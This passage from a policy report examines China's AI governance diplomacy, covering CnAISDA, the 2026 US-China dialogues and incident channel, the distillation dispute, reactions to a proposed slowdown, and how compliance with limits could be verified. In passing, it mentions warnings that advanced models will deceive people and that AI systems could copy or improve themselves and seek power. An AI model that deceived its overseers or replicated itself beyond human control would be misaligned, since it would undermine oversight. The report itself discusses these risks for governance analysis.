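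In 2018 China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these narrowly, as weapons that work without any human control from start to finish and that nobody can stop once they are running. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. China did not propose banning the development of autonomous weapons in general.

### The UN and an organisation in Shanghai

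China prefers to discuss AI at the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries. In 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. China voted in favour and the United States against. The panel assesses evidence and does not set rules, so China gave up nothing by supporting it.

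China's premier, Li Qiang, presented an action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own plan for winning the AI race. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese plan called for risk testing, the sharing of information about threats and a widely recognised safety framework, but it set no limits on models.

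Officials present the organisation mainly as a way to spread AI to developing countries and to align rules and technical standards. This could give China more influence over those standards and also help countries that American companies have neglected. China has not publicly proposed that the organisation inspect laboratories or have the power to block dangerous models.

### An institute to represent China abroad

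After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes whose tasks included testing advanced models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). CnAISDA showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing frontier models.

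CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues think this arrangement spared the government from choosing among them. Tsinghua is central to the network, since CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are there.

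Its leading figures have good connections at home and abroad. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. Andrew Yao is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Another leader, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.

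The network grew out of contacts with foreign researchers. A small group of Chinese scientists began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. Invitations to attend the Bletchley summit and to sign international statements on extinction risk made the subject more respectable in China. After the first foreign institutes appeared, the best-connected members of this group designed a body that could talk to those institutes and that Chinese leaders would accept.

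CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find this claim credible, but the organization's exact relationship to the state is unclear. Some of its members test models, including for their ability to advise on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes hard to judge. CnAISDA has no known power to demand a model from a company or delay a release, so it could bring test results to a meeting with foreign governments only if its members or the developers supplied them.

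The paper treated the July 2025 conference in Shanghai as an early test of whether CnAISDA could influence policy at home. Li Qiang presented an international plan there, but no requirement for Chinese companies to test their models. The government seems to have wanted CnAISDA more for its diplomacy than for its members' views on regulation.

### What unofficial talks achieved

Some of the same people had been meeting foreign experts for years. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Since 2023, scientists including Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. At later meetings, they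 called for research on how countries could verify that others were respecting such limits.

Some of these ideas have appeared in Chinese policy, though it is hard to prove how they got there. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2024 that concern about extreme risks had started among elite scientists and was growing in top policy circles. That July, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Two months later, TC260's first framework described AI that copies itself and seeks power.

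The dialogues have had much less effect on binding rules. No Chinese regulation contains the experts' limits, and no official statement has taken up their ideas about verification. Their clearest success may be that Chinese officials now have colleagues who can explain the technical dangers, and that foreign governments know whom to contact.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They reached most of their agreements on AI at the second meeting.

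On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York to discuss trade, tariffs and AI. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system at the meeting, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

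China and the United States agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's list of results from Xi's state visit to Washington, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

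The American version differs mainly in vocabulary. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Neither government defined an "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other.

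American officials also wanted to limit what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Beijing was warmer in public, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

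Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This exchange would be the most useful part of the dialogue for safety, because it could help each country's developers find dangerous abilities without restricting anyone. It would also carry some risk, since a rival could use a good test for hacking skills to train models to hack.

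Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Trump told reporters that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

That would be much broader than the Lima statement, but China's published account does not confirm it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account mentions neither a military agreement nor the exchange on testing. A week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen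 (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The missing detail matters because both governments wrote down the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. Until China also writes this one down, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe a human who presses a button after a machine has chosen every target.

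Even so, these meetings have produced some results. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Running AI talks through trade officials has an advantage, because both sides have strong reasons to keep those officials talking, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt a discussion of dangerous models.

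### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere use it, often on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

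That September, Sheehan and Zhuang report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models to help preserve the American lead.

The case for a slowdown depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, an American pause would slow them down too, because they would soon run short of stronger models to learn from. If they rely on it less, the fear many Americans have that Chinese companies would overtake them during a pause is more reasonable.

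Distillation also creates a safety problem for both countries, because a company can copy much of a model's ability without copying its safeguards. The two governments could discuss this without settling who stole what, but neither has publicly proposed doing so.

### The reaction to a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found some coverage of this in the Chinese press but no official response.

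That changed with Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. He asked Washington to protect that lead by stopping sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China. He also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

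The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark came two days later. *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script" and accused Amodei of using a concern for safety to hide plans to contain China. Editorials there and in *China Daily* argued that he wanted to hold back Chinese companies and then write the world's rules without China. They also accused American AI companies of using China to justify enormous spending and regulations that would keep out smaller competitors.

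Other articles in *Global Times* attacked both sides of the American debate. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who thought that both those calling for a slowdown and those opposing one aimed to contain China. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, is more conciliatory, arguing that winning the race would not protect anyone from AI's shared dangers and that cooperation is the only way forward.

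Sheehan and Zhuang noticed that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and other Americans describe China, with little about the idea of slowing down. They write that when a proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. Much of the coverage in the wider technology press was factual, and sceptics questioned Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown could work.

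The distinction between scepticism and rejection is useful, because a sceptic might support a proposal with better terms. But it may make a deal seem more likely than it is. The people who showed interest in private do not decide Chinese policy, and no senior official has publicly supported slowing down.

The US government's actions have since given the suspicious reading some support. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Amodei had asked for much the same restrictions, so the government has adopted part of the plan that restrains China but not the part that would restrain American companies.

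Trump had rejected a slowdown as bluntly as Beijing did. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In discussions of AI safety, Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. Nobody has properly tested the prediction that China won't. China has refused a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, but it has not had to answer an official American offer of the same limits for both countries.

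### Two readings of the record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, makes the optimistic case in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects statements from Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists since 2017. In 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for evaluation throughout the life of an AI system and for people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

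These statements are most convincing as evidence because they are consistent. Chinese officials made them under two American presidents, before and after Chinese companies caught up, and at forums with very different audiences. Xi's language became more specific over that period. Chinese diplomats would now find it awkward to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI as an American invention.

However, MIRI puts leaders' speeches alongside the views of scientists such as Yi Zeng, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. His opinion does not show what the government would accept. Only two of the items, the Bletchley Declaration and the nuclear statement, record something China agreed to with other governments, and neither affects how a company trains a chatbot.

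Sceptics suspect that China wants influence, access to technology, or time to catch up. The evidence is strongest for influence. China supports bodies where it has many allies, and it proposed an organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. But a government can both seek influence and worry about accidents, as the United States and Britain did when they set up their own institutes.

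The evidence on access to technology is more mixed. China complained about export controls in its 2023 initiative and again in Geneva. But in September 2026 it accepted the incident channel without winning any concession on chips. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy with a licence, because China is building its own supply. If he is right, Beijing has less reason to use AI safety talks to get American hardware.

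The suspicion that China is stalling is the hardest to test. Three years of diplomacy have placed almost no constraints on Chinese developers, as one would expect if the government wanted to delay. But the United States has not offered to restrict its own developers in return, and its officials have openly said they want to stay ahead, so the lack of constraints cannot be blamed on China alone.

### Inspection and silence on verification

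China prefers UN bodies and voluntary codes for AI, as it has for risky biology. Its response to inspections can't yet be fully compared, because no government has asked to inspect a Chinese AI company after an accident. China has asked for a binding protocol with verification for biological weapons but has made no comparable proposal for frontier AI, which should worry anyone optimistic about coordination.

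The incident channel depends on prompt reporting, which is where China did worst in handling biological risks. It will work only if officials learn of a dangerous event quickly and pass embarrassing news to their main rival. Chinese developers have no specific duty to report dangerous model behaviour, so the government might not learn of it. However, the best-known incident of 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, and the channel's first real test may be whether Washington uses it to report an incident.

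A limit on training would be difficult to verify without access to data centres. Training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments could declare their biggest data centres and let inspectors compare the chips, power use and computer logs with what the operators reported. Inspectors would still struggle to find smaller sites, or to tell training from other work without seeing trade secrets. Better methods also let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips, so any threshold would soon need revising.

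Some researchers want to build checks into AI chips, for example by having them report their location. China reacted badly to a related idea in July 2025, when the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. China could fairly object to a system that only Americans control, but it might be more open to one designed jointly.

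Limits on release would be easier to check, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, and foreign testers can download the model and measure what it can do. But outsiders could not see models that a company or an army keeps for its own use, so such a deal would not cover some of the most dangerous systems.

None of China's main official texts, from the 2023 initiative to the September 2026 list, limits training or release or proposes a way to check such a limit. Zhang Jun called for evaluation but did not specify who would do it or whether foreigners could see the results. But Chinese officials have not publicly ruled out verification. An American proposal for routine inspections in both countries would force them to take a position, and China's record with chemical plants suggests that they might not simply refuse.
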